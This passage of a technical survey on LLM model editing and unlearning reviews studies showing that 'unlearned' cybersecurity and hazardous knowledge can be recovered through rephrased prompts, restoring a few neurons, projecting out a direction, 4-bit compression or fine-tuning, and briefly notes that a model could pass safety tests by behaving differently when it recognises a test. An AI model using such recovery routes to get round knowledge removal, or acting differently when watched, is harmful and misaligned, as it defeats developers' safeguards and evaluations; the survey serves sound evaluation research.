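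Researchers have studied this mostly in unlearning, which usually means fine-tuning a model to forget a body of text while keeping its other abilities. The simplest check is to ask for the forgotten information in a different way. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) tried eight kinds of prompt, including role-play, appeals to authority and sentences to complete, on models trained with four unlearning methods. In what appears to be the same study, researchers from Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026).

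A model can also seem to have forgotten something when only the format of its answers has changed. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) found that some unlearned models scored poorly on multiple-choice questions because they no longer answered in the expected form.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined 23 public models that others had trained to forget cybersecurity knowledge. The models' accuracy on WMDP-cyber, the standard test of 1,987 multiple-choice questions, had dropped towards chance. Shone and Dunlap ignored the letters A to D and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the text of the four answers. According to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026), 14 of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the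 questions that the original model had answered correctly.

The methods hid the answers in two main ways. In the models that did best on the standard test, some neurons responded 20 to 100 times more strongly to cybersecurity text than before, and the resulting noise disrupted the calculation. Other methods, including gradient ascent, let the model compute the answer in its middle layers and then suppressed it near the output. These methods also disturbed the model's processing of unrelated text.

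Changes inside the models support this account. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026) reports that in several models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state brought some correct answers back to first place. Restoring random neurons did almost nothing. An editor can project out a single direction to remove a behaviour, but for two methods, K-FADE and CUT, doing so removed the obstruction and raised the share of correct answers in first place from 32–47% to 72–84%.

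This is strong evidence that much of the knowledge survived, though recognising a correct answer takes less knowledge than producing one. Shone and Dunlap did not test whether the models could help anyone carry out an attack. Unlearning also sometimes does more than suppress knowledge. *unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow* found that RMU, a common method, adds a large amount of junk to the residual stream, but that some knowledge remained inaccessible after the junk was removed.

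Changing the weights again is a more demanding test, and it can happen by accident when someone compresses a model to save memory. *reversing unlearning with compression techniques* measured the probability of supposedly forgotten answers before and after storing the weights with fewer bits:

| Unlearning method | Before compression | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.028 | 0.033 | 0.672 |
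| RMU | 0.067 | 0.083 | 0.649 |
| SimNPO | 0.088 | 0.096 | 0.210 |

Rounding probably explains this. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54 and compression rounds to the nearest tenth, both versions become 0.5 and the difference is lost. Finer rounding preserves more of the change.

Fine-tuning is usually the hardest test to pass. It tends to recover at least as much as prompting does, according to earlier work cited in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025). But if the training examples contain the missing facts, the model may relearn them. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger avoided this in 2024 by training on some of the forgotten facts and testing on others that nobody could infer from them. One of the datasets in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* consists of random birthdays, where one person's birthday reveals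 nothing about another's. Training this way recovered 88% of the pre-unlearning accuracy on facts from the model's original training, according to the abstract published by MATS, a research training programme.

Recovery scores can also be misleading. In *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, fine-tuning on school mathematics raised scores on hazardous questions for five of six unlearning methods. Only 40% to 47% of the recovered answers seemed genuine, and the rest came with contradictory reasoning or broken text.

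Choosing which weights to edit can make the removal of a fact more durable. *Robust Unlearning via Mechanistic Localizations* (Guo, 2024) reports that unlearning held up better under new formats and retraining when it was restricted to components with a known role in recalling facts. Choosing components by automated methods allowed smaller edits, but these were much less robust. Location may therefore matter more for removing a fact than Hase and colleagues found it did for writing one, because any surviving copy can bring the old answer back.

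Erasing a fact completely is difficult because the model stores it in many places. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. For 15 of 18 test facts, it took between 44 and 273, 新智元 reports. When they disrupted the neurons that helped a model name Gabriel García Márquez as the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, it named Jorge Luis Borges instead. Some of those neurons may also help the model recall facts that the editor wants to keep. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes research that addresses the problem during training, by teaching a model to keep dual-use knowledge in compartments that developers can later remove.

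## Measuring what else changed

An editor knows in advance which behaviour should change, but side effects can appear anywhere, and no set of tests covers everything a model does. It makes sense to start with behaviour closely related to the edit, where damage is most likely, and then test unrelated text, general abilities, long answers and safety behaviour. Each test should run on both the original and the edited model, with the same prompts and settings, so that mistakes the original already made are not counted as side effects.

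### Prompts that share the subject or the answer

If an edit makes a model place the Space Needle in Paris, the prompts closest to the edit are about other facts on the Space Needle, such as its height. Next come prompts about other Seattle landmarks, because their keys may overlap with the edited one, and then prompts about landmarks that really are in Paris. CounterFact's specificity test covers only the other Seattle landmarks, and the model passes on a prompt if it still gives "Seattle" a higher probability than "Paris".

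This test was too easy. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) edited GPT-2 Medium to place the Louvre in Rome. When a prompt mentioned the Louvre before "Obama was born in", the edited model answered "Rome". They call these errors "loud facts". Mentioning the Louvre also raised the scores of related words such as "Vatican", which a comparison between "Paris" and "Rome" can't detect.

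Their stricter benchmark, CounterFact+, puts the edited statement in front of every test prompt. These are the shares of prompts on which GPT-J still preferred the true answer:

| Version of GPT-J | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 83% | 63% |
| Fine-tuned in one layer | 79% | 54% |
| Edited with MEMIT | 82% | 40% |
| Edited with ROME | 79% | 33% |

The first row is the baseline for the others. A sentence stating that someone's mother tongue is English makes "English" a likelier answer to the next question even in an unedited model, and this alone lowered the score by 20 points. ROME's score fell by 46 points and MEMIT's by 42, so the edits account for roughly 26 and 22 of those points. Fine-tuning's score fell by only five points more than the unedited model's, but fine-tuning also generalises less well to paraphrases, so part of its advantage may come from making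 a weaker edit.

Tests of this kind only find side effects that someone thought to ask about, and they need a known answer for every prompt.

### The next-token distribution

Comparing the two models' full predictions removes the need for known answers. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which also appears in ROME's search for a value vector:

KL = Σ P(w) log(P(w) / P*(w))

P(w) is the original model's probability for token w, P*(w) is the edited model's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The divergence is zero if the predictions are identical. Suppose the original model gives "Seattle" 80%, "Tacoma" 15% and "Paris" 5%, and the edited model gives them 30%, 60% and 10%. "Seattle" is still ahead of "Paris", so the edited model passes CounterFact's test. But it would now answer "Tacoma", and the KL divergence is 0.54 (using natural logarithms).

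Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues added this measure to their benchmark in 2023. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) dropped the reference answers altogether because they had found that these were often irrelevant to the model under test. On 2,000 of zsRE's specificity questions, unedited Llama 3 8B Instruct agreed with the dataset's answer only about a third of the time. They instead use the KL divergence and the overlap between the two models' most likely next tokens, which is easier to interpret.

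They then made 2,000 MEMIT edits to this model in one batch, repeating the experiment with different values of λ, the strength with which MEMIT protects old associations:

| λ | Old answer preferred to new | Same top token as the original |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 89.3% | 100% |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7% | 95.4% |
| 150,000 | 89.2% | 86.5% |
| 15,000 (usual setting) | 87.7% | 76.8% |
| 1,500 | 87.2% | 74.3% |
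| 150 | 87.1% | 74.1% |

At the usual setting, the older score fell by less than two points, but the most likely next token changed on almost a quarter of the prompts. The older score also hardly changed when λ changed by a factor of 10,000. When Liu and colleagues ranked ten editing methods on two datasets, the rankings by older specificity scores were almost uncorrelated (an average correlation of 0.10), whereas the rankings by token overlap and KL divergence largely agreed (0.82).

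A different top token isn't necessarily a mistake, since a model that switches from "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" to "MIT" is still giving the same answer. The measure also covers only the first token after the prompt, so it misses an answer that begins the same way and goes wrong later.

The same comparison works on random text. This text should include computer code and conversation, because ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit protect keys sampled from Wikipedia. The largest divergences are worth recording as well as the average, since an edit that ruins one passage in a thousand will barely change the average.

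### Perplexity and general benchmarks

Perplexity has an extreme form of this weakness. It is the exponential of the average of −log P, where P is the probability the model gives to each token that actually comes next. If an edit made one token in 10,000 a million times less probable and left the rest alone, a perplexity of 17.30 would rise only to 17.32. Perplexity takes little compute to measure and reliably detects a model that can no longer write, but it can miss the loss of a skill. For example, Gemini's edits in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* interfered with other tasks, but only two of the 16 raised perplexity by more than a point.

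General benchmarks test skills more directly, but averaging their scores can hide a loss in one skill. *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing* (2026) tested edits to a model's conversational style on seven benchmarks. Most scores held, but TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, fell by 3 to 4 points. That drop would have lowered the average of all seven by only about half a point.

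Benchmarks mostly use short-answer or multiple-choice questions, which limits what they can measure about safety. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, made ordinary factual edits and found that most methods preserved general abilities for a few dozen edits, though safety could already weaken somewhat. But they measured safety with TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions and ToxiGen, in which the model classifies statements. Neither tests whether a model will refuse a harmful request. With many methods, the safety scores improved again at 100 edits, which probably doesn't mean the models had become safer.

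### Long answers and safety behaviour

Finding changes in how a model behaves requires letting it write full answers and then judging them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) presents a method for doing this with known error margins. Kaplan fine-tuned two models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, then asked them about other topics, such as whether they would take more resources than a task required or accept being shut down. A separate language model classified the answers.

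Every model answered every question twice. Both sets of answers came from the same weights, so any difference between them was noise, typically about 3 points on the questions about self-interest. Most of the noise in comparisons between models came from randomness in the models' answers, not from the classifier, so asking more questions would improve precision more than using a better classifier.

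Two of Kaplan's results are relevant to testing an edit. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score did not change even though the model had become clearly more self-interested. Later, Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on advice that was three-quarters harmful. When the model could reason before answering, its self-interest score was only 1.2 points worse than that of a copy trained on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, the gap was 30.4 points. These models had been through much more training than a typical edit involves, but running the safety tests both with and without reasoning takes little extra effort.

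Judging a model's answers can still miss a change that affects only things the judge fails to notice. A model could also pass if it behaves differently when it recognises a test.

### A safety change that the benchmarks missed

Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2024), in *How (un)ethical are instruction-centric responses of LLMs?*, measured both general abilities and harmful answers after using ROME to insert harmful material into Llama-2-7B. They report benchmark scores for the edited models that gave the most and the fewest harmful answers:

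| Benchmark | Unedited | Most harmful answers | Fewest harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (questions on many subjects) | 45.15% | 44.73% | 44.88% |
| HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) | 78.6% | 77.9% | 78.2% |
| TruthfulQA, one correct option | 29.87% | 29.15% | 27.34% |
| TruthfulQA, several correct options | 45.16% | 45.31% | 44.89% |

MMLU scores changed by at most half a point. The only drop of more than a point was on one version of TruthfulQA, in the model that gave the fewest harmful answers.

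The answers to harmful requests changed much more. Averaged over seven subject areas, the share that GPT-4 judged harmful rose from about 75% to 94% under one prompting method and from 83% to 86% under another, but fell from 87% to 83% under a third. The abstract gives a larger change for a related measure, but it compares an average over four unedited models with edited Llama-2-7B alone.

Because the inserted material was itself harmful, this case doesn't show that correcting a landmark's location would weaken a model's refusals. It does show that a steady MMLU score is weak evidence that refusals are unchanged.

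### Gains and losses that cancel

Even a direct safety test can hide changes if it reports only a total. Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024), in *Sowing the Wind, Reaping the Whirlwind*, made one ROME edit to Llama-2-7B and classified its answers to harmful questions before and after. On questions about science and technology, the share of harmful answers was 29.9% both times, but they were not all answers to the same questions:

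| | Safe after | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|
| Safe before | 61.5% | 8.6% |
| Harmful before | 8.6% | 21.3% |

About one answer in six switched category after the edit. Some of these switches may be due to chance, because a model that samples its answers will switch a few of them each time it runs. Running the unedited model twice shows how many switches to expect without an edit.

The same thing can happen on any benchmark. If an edit breaks ten of a model's correct answers on a 100-question test and fixes ten wrong ones, its accuracy stays the same, but the model is worse for a user who relied on the answers that broke.

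### How many questions are enough

For a model that gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

At 50% accuracy on 50 questions, the standard error is √(0.25/50) = 0.071, or about 7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about 14 points in each direction, so a 50-problem test like the one in *Beyond Learning* can't reliably detect a change of a few answers.

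Putting the same questions to both models removes much of the noise, because an edit leaves most answers as they were. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference on each question. That difference is −1 for a lost answer, +1 for a gained one and 0 otherwise. Suppose an edit loses 3% of answers and gains 2%. The average difference is −0.01, and the variance is

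0.03 + 0.02 − 0.01² = 0.0499

The number of questions needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / δ²

where δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The value 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. For a net loss of one point,

n = 7.84 × 0.0499 / 0.01² ≈ 3,900

If the two models answered separate sets of questions at about 50% accuracy, the variance would be 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and each model would need about 39,000 questions. On a test of 50 questions, this edit would change only two or three answers.

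These figures assume independent questions. Ten paraphrases of one fact tend to succeed or fail together, so they carry much less information than ten different facts. On one reading benchmark, Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error. Kaplan's test of self-interest had 180 prompts, six wordings of each of 30 questions, so the analysis treats the 30 questions as the independent units.

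When answers vary from run to run, sampling several per question and averaging the scores helps. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Setting the sampling temperature to zero is a poor substitute, because it changes the behaviour under test.

Running many tests creates false alarms. With 20 benchmarks and a 5% threshold, an average of one will appear to change even if none did. *evalci* (2026) re-analysed a public ranking of models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models were not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. But when checking for side effects, a strict correction makes real damage easier to miss. Repeating any suspicious result on new questions is safer.

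A nonsignificant result also doesn't prove that nothing changed. Suppose an edit flips 5% of 1,000 answers, for a net loss of half a percentage point. The standard error is 0.7 points, and the 90% confidence interval runs from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 0.7. The edit passes if the editor can accept a loss of two points, but the result doesn't show that the loss is below one. Kaplan reports such an interval whenever a test finds no drift.

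### Control conditions

A real side effect may have little to do with the specific edit. Three controls help to find its cause.

A random edit used as a control should change the same matrices by the same total amount, with the same number of nonzero changes. If it does as much damage as the real edit, then disturbing those weights is enough to explain the damage. Skianis and Likas used such a control to check that their editors' changes had a specific effect. Fable's edits shifted the residual stream in much the same direction as examples in the prompt did (an average cosine similarity of 0.70), while the random edits shifted it in an almost unrelated direction (0.04). This control is lenient because random changes tend to cancel out, so a deliberate edit can easily do more harm than a random one of the same size.

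The best control for a transplant is a second source model that had equivalent training but lacks the target behaviour. If the same components from this model change the target model just as much, the behaviour isn't what made the difference. Kaplan's fine-tuning experiments included a similar control. The original Qwen model refused 87% of harmful requests, a copy trained on harmful medical advice refused 62%, and a control copy trained on correct answers to the same questions refused 79%. Part of the 25-point drop may therefore come from fine-tuning itself, but the test had only 35 requests, so the 8-point difference between the original and the control could be due to chance.

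Fine-tuning a model on the same data the editor used shows whether a side effect is specific to editing. On CounterFact+, fine-tuning did much less damage than ROME, which suggests that much of ROME's damage came from the method rather than the new fact. The comparison is fair only if both methods change the target equally well, since a method that barely changes anything will have few side effects.

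### Accepting or rejecting an edit

1. Before editing, set the largest acceptable loss for each test and work out how many questions it takes to detect one.
2. Run the original model twice to measure the noise.
3. Test the edited model on nearby prompts, random text, perplexity, separate benchmarks, long answers and safety, and count gains and losses separately.
4. Run the safety tests with reasoning on and off, and don't let a gain elsewhere make up for a loss on them.
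5. Reject the edit if any loss clearly exceeds its limit. If a confidence interval includes both acceptable and unacceptable losses, add questions before deciding.
6. Read a sample of the lost answers, since a changed wording may be harmless and a single dangerous answer may not be.
7. If fine-tuning makes the same change with less damage, use it instead.
8. Keep the original weights, because some side effects will only appear in use.

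## What many edits do to a model, and how to limit the damage

A single edit can pass every test and still leave small changes elsewhere in the model. In sequential editing, where someone applies many edits one after another, these changes add up. Later edits can undo earlier ones, and the model can lose abilities unrelated to the edited facts.

Three studies in 2024 drew attention to the damage that editing can do to a model. Gu, Xu and colleagues found in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* that editing a model's weights can overfit it to the edited facts and weaken its other abilities. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli described a gradual decline that ends in collapse in *Model Editing at Scale Leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*. Yang, Sun and colleagues warned in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* that a few edits can be enough to cause collapse.

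Results suggest that MEMIT works better when it makes all the edits in one batch. Meng and colleagues used it to make 10,000 edits to GPT-J in a single batch and measured 98.9% efficacy. Yang and colleagues, who developed FisherEdit, used MEMIT to make 975 edits to Llama 3 8B in successive batches of 100 and measured 48.0%, which is close to chance. The models differ, so batching may not explain the whole gap.

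### AlphaEdit at 10,000 edits

AlphaEdit copes much better with successive batches, and its developers tested it on up to 3,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan continued to 10,000, again in batches of 100. Each cell gives efficacy and then specificity on CounterFact, in percent:

| Model | Unedited | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7.8 / 89.5 | 99.3 / 69.0 | 49.0 / 49.5 | 69.4 / 52.9 |
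| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2 / 87.1 | 97.5 / 66.5 | 48.2 / 46.7 | 47.5 / 44.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1 / 78.1 | 99.5 / 66.1 | 49.2 / 51.3 | 48.5 / 51.8 |
| GPT-J | 15.7 / 83.4 | 99.8 / 75.7 | 48.3 / 51.4 | 97.8 / 62.2 |

At 2,000 edits, nearly every edit works, but specificity has fallen by 8 to 21 points. At 5,000, all four models score close to 50% on both measures, about what random guessing would give. Their fluency scores, which measure how varied the generated text is, fall by at least a third between 2,000 and 5,000 edits.

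GPT-J's recovery is hard to explain. At 10,000 edits, about 217 fail. Even if all of those were among the first 5,000, nearly 96% of the first 5,000 would now work, compared with only 48% at the 5,000-edit mark. AlphaEdit does not redo old edits, and its formula penalizes later edits for changing their outputs. GPT-J also declined only gradually in the general tests that Suresh and Hariharan ran after every 1,000 edits. They suggest that the drop at 5,000 could reflect a structural limit common to all four models, and leave open whether GPT-J's recovery is real. A fault in the runs or the scoring at 5,000 edits seems more likely than a real recovery.

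On the general tests, Llama 3 8B started with the highest scores and lost the most. Its score fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 on MMLU, and from above 0.8 to below 0.1 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Guessing would normally score higher than 0.1 on either test, so the edited model had probably stopped giving usable answers, in addition to anything it had forgotten. Its score on everyday reasoning fell gradually to the level of GPT-J and GPT-2 XL. Those two older models changed less, partly because their scores were lower to begin with.

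Safety behaviour, measured with XSTest, also got worse. XSTest mixes dangerous requests, which a model should refuse, with harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. Llama 3 8B's score held until about 5,000 edits, then dropped sharply to the level of the other three models. The combined score doesn't show whether the model had begun to answer dangerous requests or to refuse harmless ones.

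Some damage may begin much earlier. Suresh and Hariharan found that their edited models wrote incoherent text, and traced part of the problem to a function in AlphaEdit's code that mishandles prompts of different lengths. Replacing the function appeared to fix the output of the unedited models, but the edited ones still wrote incoherently. Suresh and Hariharan could not tell whether another bug remained or the edits had damaged the models. If the edits were the cause, a model can score 99% on efficacy and still be unable to write a coherent paragraph.

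### Why other studies find damage sooner

Three papers that propose rival methods tested AlphaEdit or AnyEdit, which applies AlphaEdit-style updates to long texts. They report failures that are more severe or occur after fewer edits. *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called SPHERE, *ManiEdit* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) deals with long passages of text, and *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping edits outside the model's weights.

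| Source | Edits | Batch size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues (FisherEdit) | 975 from CounterFact, Llama 3 8B | 100 | Lower scores on programming and difficult science questions |
| Liu and colleagues (SPHERE) | 15,000 from CounterFact, Llama 3 8B | 100 | 4.4% efficacy |
| Liu and colleagues (SPHERE) | 15,000 from zsRE, Llama 3 8B | 100 | 86.6% efficacy |
| Liu and colleagues (Latent Knowledge Scalpel) | 10,000 from zsRE, Llama 2 7B | All at once | 12.1% efficacy |
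| Liu and colleagues (ManiEdit) | 100 long texts with AnyEdit, Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | Accuracy near zero on three basic language tests |

The choice of benchmark probably explains the FisherEdit result, because the reproduction used the same dataset and batch size. Yang and colleagues tested programming and graduate-level science, but Suresh and Hariharan did not.

The SPHERE experiments also use a stricter scoring rule, which counts an edit as successful only if the new answer is the model's top prediction. A broken model scores close to zero under this rule, compared with about 50% under the looser one, so the results of 4.4% after 15,000 edits and 69.4% after 10,000 differ less than they appear to.

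The two SPHERE rows give the clearest evidence that the kind of edit matters, because they share a model, a number of edits and a batch size. Before any editing, Llama 3 8B scored 35.4% on the zsRE answers but only 0.5% on CounterFact's, which are false by design, so CounterFact requires much larger changes. Long texts require even more, since AnyEdit cuts each one into chunks of about 50 tokens and edits every chunk. Editing 100 texts can therefore take several hundred updates.

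None of these comparisons isolates the effect of batch size. AlphaEdit did far worse with 10,000 zsRE edits at once than with 15,000 in batches, but the models were different, and the long texts were added one at a time. To isolate the effect, a study would have to make the same edits to the same model in batches of several sizes.

### Overlapping keys and growing updates

Leakage between overlapping keys builds up over many edits. If edit i changes its own key's output by rᵢ, and a fraction cᵢ of that leaks to an unrelated key, then after n edits the unrelated key's output has moved by

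c₁r₁ + c₂r₂ + … + cₙrₙ

Suppose each correction rᵢ has length 1 and 1% of it leaks into the output for an unrelated key. If the corrections point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and the total leakage grows with the square root of the number of edits n, reaching 0.1 after 100 edits and 1 after 10,000. If they all point the same way, it reaches 1 after 100 edits. Edits that move many landmarks to Paris would probably be closer to the second case. If the unrelated key belongs to an earlier edit, the leakage can undo that edit.

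Protecting every earlier key prevents this, but it leaves less room for each new edit. Each edited matrix in Llama 3 8B takes an input of 14,336 dimensions. If n earlier keys pointed in random directions, the part of a new key outside all of them would have a relative length of about

√(1 − n/14,336)

The correction can use only that part, so its size must be multiplied by the inverse of this number, which is 1.2 after 5,000 edits, 1.8 after 10,000 and 6.5 after 14,000. Real keys overlap more than random ones, so the correction has to grow sooner. The results at 10,000 edits fit this account. GPT-J has the widest matrices (16,384 dimensions) and kept the most edits, followed by Llama 3 8B. The two models that stayed near 50% have 8,192 and 6,400 dimensions, fewer than the number of edits. Width doesn't explain why all four models did equally badly at 5,000 edits.

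Updates can also grow out of control. Yang and colleagues varied the strength of AlphaEdit's size penalty. At 10⁻³ or above, updates stayed bounded through the whole series of edits. At 10⁻⁴ they occasionally spiked in size, and at 10⁻⁵ they grew by many orders of magnitude, even though the projection was still applied. A likely reason is that the editor calculates each correction from the current weights, so if earlier edits have pushed an output far from its target, the next correction has to be larger.

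Liu and colleagues, in the SPHERE paper, looked at the directions of the weights instead of their size. They treat each row of the edited matrix as a point on a sphere and measure how tightly the points cluster. Using one common form of the measure, a pair of rows at an angle θ contributes

1 / (2(1 − cos θ))

Two rows at right angles contribute 0.5 to the total, and two rows 10 degrees apart contribute about 33. Over 5,000 edits with six methods, editing performance dropped when the total changed sharply. Most methods collapsed before 3,000 edits, while AlphaEdit lasted longest and kept the rows most evenly spread. This is a correlation, and large, badly aimed updates could cause both the clustering and the collapse. The researchers also prove that a large change in the total implies some damage to stored outputs, but they assume that the stored keys are all at right angles, which is the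 case in which edits would interfere least.

### Interference weights

Overlap between keys is one result of superposition, and a model's connections have a similar problem. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, studied it in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The model's 4,096 tokens share a 256-dimensional residual stream, so most of them overlap with others. The researchers multiplied the model's matrices together to calculate the direct connection, which they call a virtual weight, between every pair of components, such as an input token and an output token.

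Some virtual weights are large but useless. For example, the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this connection affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. Researchers call such connections interference weights and attribute them to the need to fit many connections through a narrow residual stream.

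When one path through the model favours a wrong token, the other paths usually outweigh it. When the model completed the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the direct path favoured "Mrs", the attention path "ely" and the MLP path "ATION". The model still produced the correct final "E" because all three paths gave it a fairly high score. An edit that changes only the MLP path could upset this balance and cause the model to produce a wrong token in a context unrelated to the edited fact. Turner and colleagues didn't test editing, so this is an inference from how the model works.

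Most of the model's virtual weights matter very little. Removing the least effective 70% raised its loss by only 0.01, compared with a training loss of about 3.3. But an editor can't delete just the harmful ones, because the model's 2.9 million parameters produce about 331 million virtual weights, so changing any parameter changes many virtual weights.

### One weight that cripples a model

A single weight can be indispensable to a model. In an experiment on OLMo-1B, setting one weight to zero in the output matrix of an early MLP layer raised perplexity on a sample of Wikipedia text from 17.4 to 2,884. Given "Paris is in France. Tokyo is in", the edited model continued with "the ocean" and kept repeating it.

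The researcher then froze the model and trained a correction to the one row of the matrix that had contained the deleted weight. 400 short training steps on a laptop lowered perplexity to 25.2 and reversed about 93% of the damage, measured by loss. The correction spread the repair over many other entries in the row instead of restoring the old weight, and its norm was almost three times that of the original row. Keeping only its 16 largest entries made the model much worse again.

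This is one weight in one small model, and the researcher chose it because earlier work had identified it as critical. But ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all edit matrices of this kind, usually in higher layers. The case also shows that the number of changed weights and the total size of the change don't reliably predict an edit's effect.

### Penalising changes to sensitive weights

Nearly all the figures below come from the methods' own developers, who also ran the rival methods. Such comparisons can go wrong. In the FisherEdit results for Qwen2.5-7B, for example, ROME and another editor, PRUNE, have identical efficacy, generalisation and specificity to two decimal places, which would be very unlikely if both had really changed the model.

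FisherEdit takes account of how unevenly importance is spread. Yang and colleagues run 1,000 MMLU questions through the original model and estimate the sensitivity of each weight from the gradient of the loss L:

Fᵢⱼ = average of (∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ)²

They then penalise the new update by

λ Σ Fᵢⱼ Δᵢⱼ²

so changing a sensitive weight costs more. Suppose the key is (1, 1). A row of the matrix whose two weights have sensitivities 9 and 1 makes 10% of its correction through the first weight and 90% through the second. For a row with sensitivities 1 and 9, the shares are reversed. ROME's weighting can't make this distinction, because it uses the same pattern for every row.

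In one edited layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the top 1% of weights accounted for 53% of the total sensitivity, compared with 30% for Olmo-3-7B and 17% for Llama 3 8B.

After 975 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, FisherEdit reached 99.9% efficacy and 75.7% specificity, compared with 99.8% and 73.3% for AlphaEdit. Scores on programming, science and instruction following stayed stable. With FisherEdit, perplexity rose slightly, from 10.8 after 200 edits to 11.1 after all 975. It rose more with AlphaEdit.

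FisherEdit's gain in specificity nearly disappeared when Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the edits in three random orders. Average specificity was 73.9% for FisherEdit and 73.8% for AlphaEdit. FisherEdit still generalised better, at 92.7% to AlphaEdit's 90.2%. In the original order, weakening AlphaEdit's size penalty brought its average over the three measures to within 0.3 points of FisherEdit's.

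FisherEdit took 18 minutes to prepare, compared with almost 11 hours for AlphaEdit. But it was tested with about 1,000 edits, which is too few to show whether it would avoid the collapse that Suresh and Hariharan observed after more edits.

### Keeping the weights spread out

SPHERE modifies an update that another method has already calculated. It finds the directions along which the rows of the original matrix vary most, collects them in a matrix U, and reduces the part of the update that lies along them:

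Δ′ = Δ(I − αUUᵀ)

Setting α = 1 removes that part of the update, and smaller values only shrink it. AlphaEdit protects directions that ordinary keys use. SPHERE needs no sample of text because it instead protects directions that stand out in the weights themselves.

The projection can weaken the edit. Suppose the key is (1, 1) and the original update is r times the row (0.5, 0.5), which changes the output for that key by r. If SPHERE protects the first dimension completely, the row becomes (0, 0.5), and the output changes by only half of r.

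These are the results for Llama 3 8B after 15,000 edits in batches of 100. All scores use the stricter rule:

| Measure | Unedited | AlphaEdit | AlphaEdit with SPHERE |
|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE efficacy | 35.4% | 86.6% | 90.0% |
| zsRE specificity | 38.0% | 28.8% | 45.4% |
| CounterFact efficacy | 0.5% | 4.4% | 52.9% |
| CounterFact generalisation | 0.4% | 1.7% | 32.1% |
| CounterFact specificity | 18.1% | 0.6% | 5.0% |

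SPHERE greatly improved results on CounterFact, but almost half of the edits still failed, and the model answered just over a quarter as many related prompts correctly as it had before editing. Liu and colleagues report that its scores on four general tests, including school mathematics and BoolQ, still stayed at their original level. The damage was concentrated near the edits, where general benchmarks would miss it.

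The projection adds 3% to 7% to the editing time and works with other editors. Adding it to existing methods raised their efficacy after 3,000 edits by an average of 49% in relative terms.

### Editing long texts with ManiEdit

ManiEdit is designed for passages of text, which contain many possible keys. Its developers picture the keys as lying near a curved surface, or manifold, but the calculation uses familiar matrices. If Σ is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary keys, the smallest possible disturbance that still changes a key's output by r is

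cost = |r|² / (kᵀΣ⁻¹k)

ManiEdit cuts the text at tokens for which the denominator is large, because their keys point in directions that are rare in ordinary text. For example, if Σ is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, an edit at the key (1, 0) causes damage of 4|r|², and the same edit at (0, 1) causes a quarter as much.

ManiEdit roughly reverses AlphaEdit's approach to protecting existing knowledge. It penalises changes to ordinary keys, as MEMIT does, and uses a projection to steer updates away from the keys of earlier edits. The projection doesn't protect earlier edits exactly, because the final formula also weights the update by Σ⁻¹, which can turn it partly back towards their keys.

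Liu and colleagues edited 500 texts into Qwen2.5-7B, one at a time. Accuracy rose from 93.8% to 94.2% on judging sentiment, fell from 83.6% to 82.5% on judging grammar, and stayed at 76.5% on recognising paraphrases. With AnyEdit, accuracy on all three tasks was close to zero after 100 texts.

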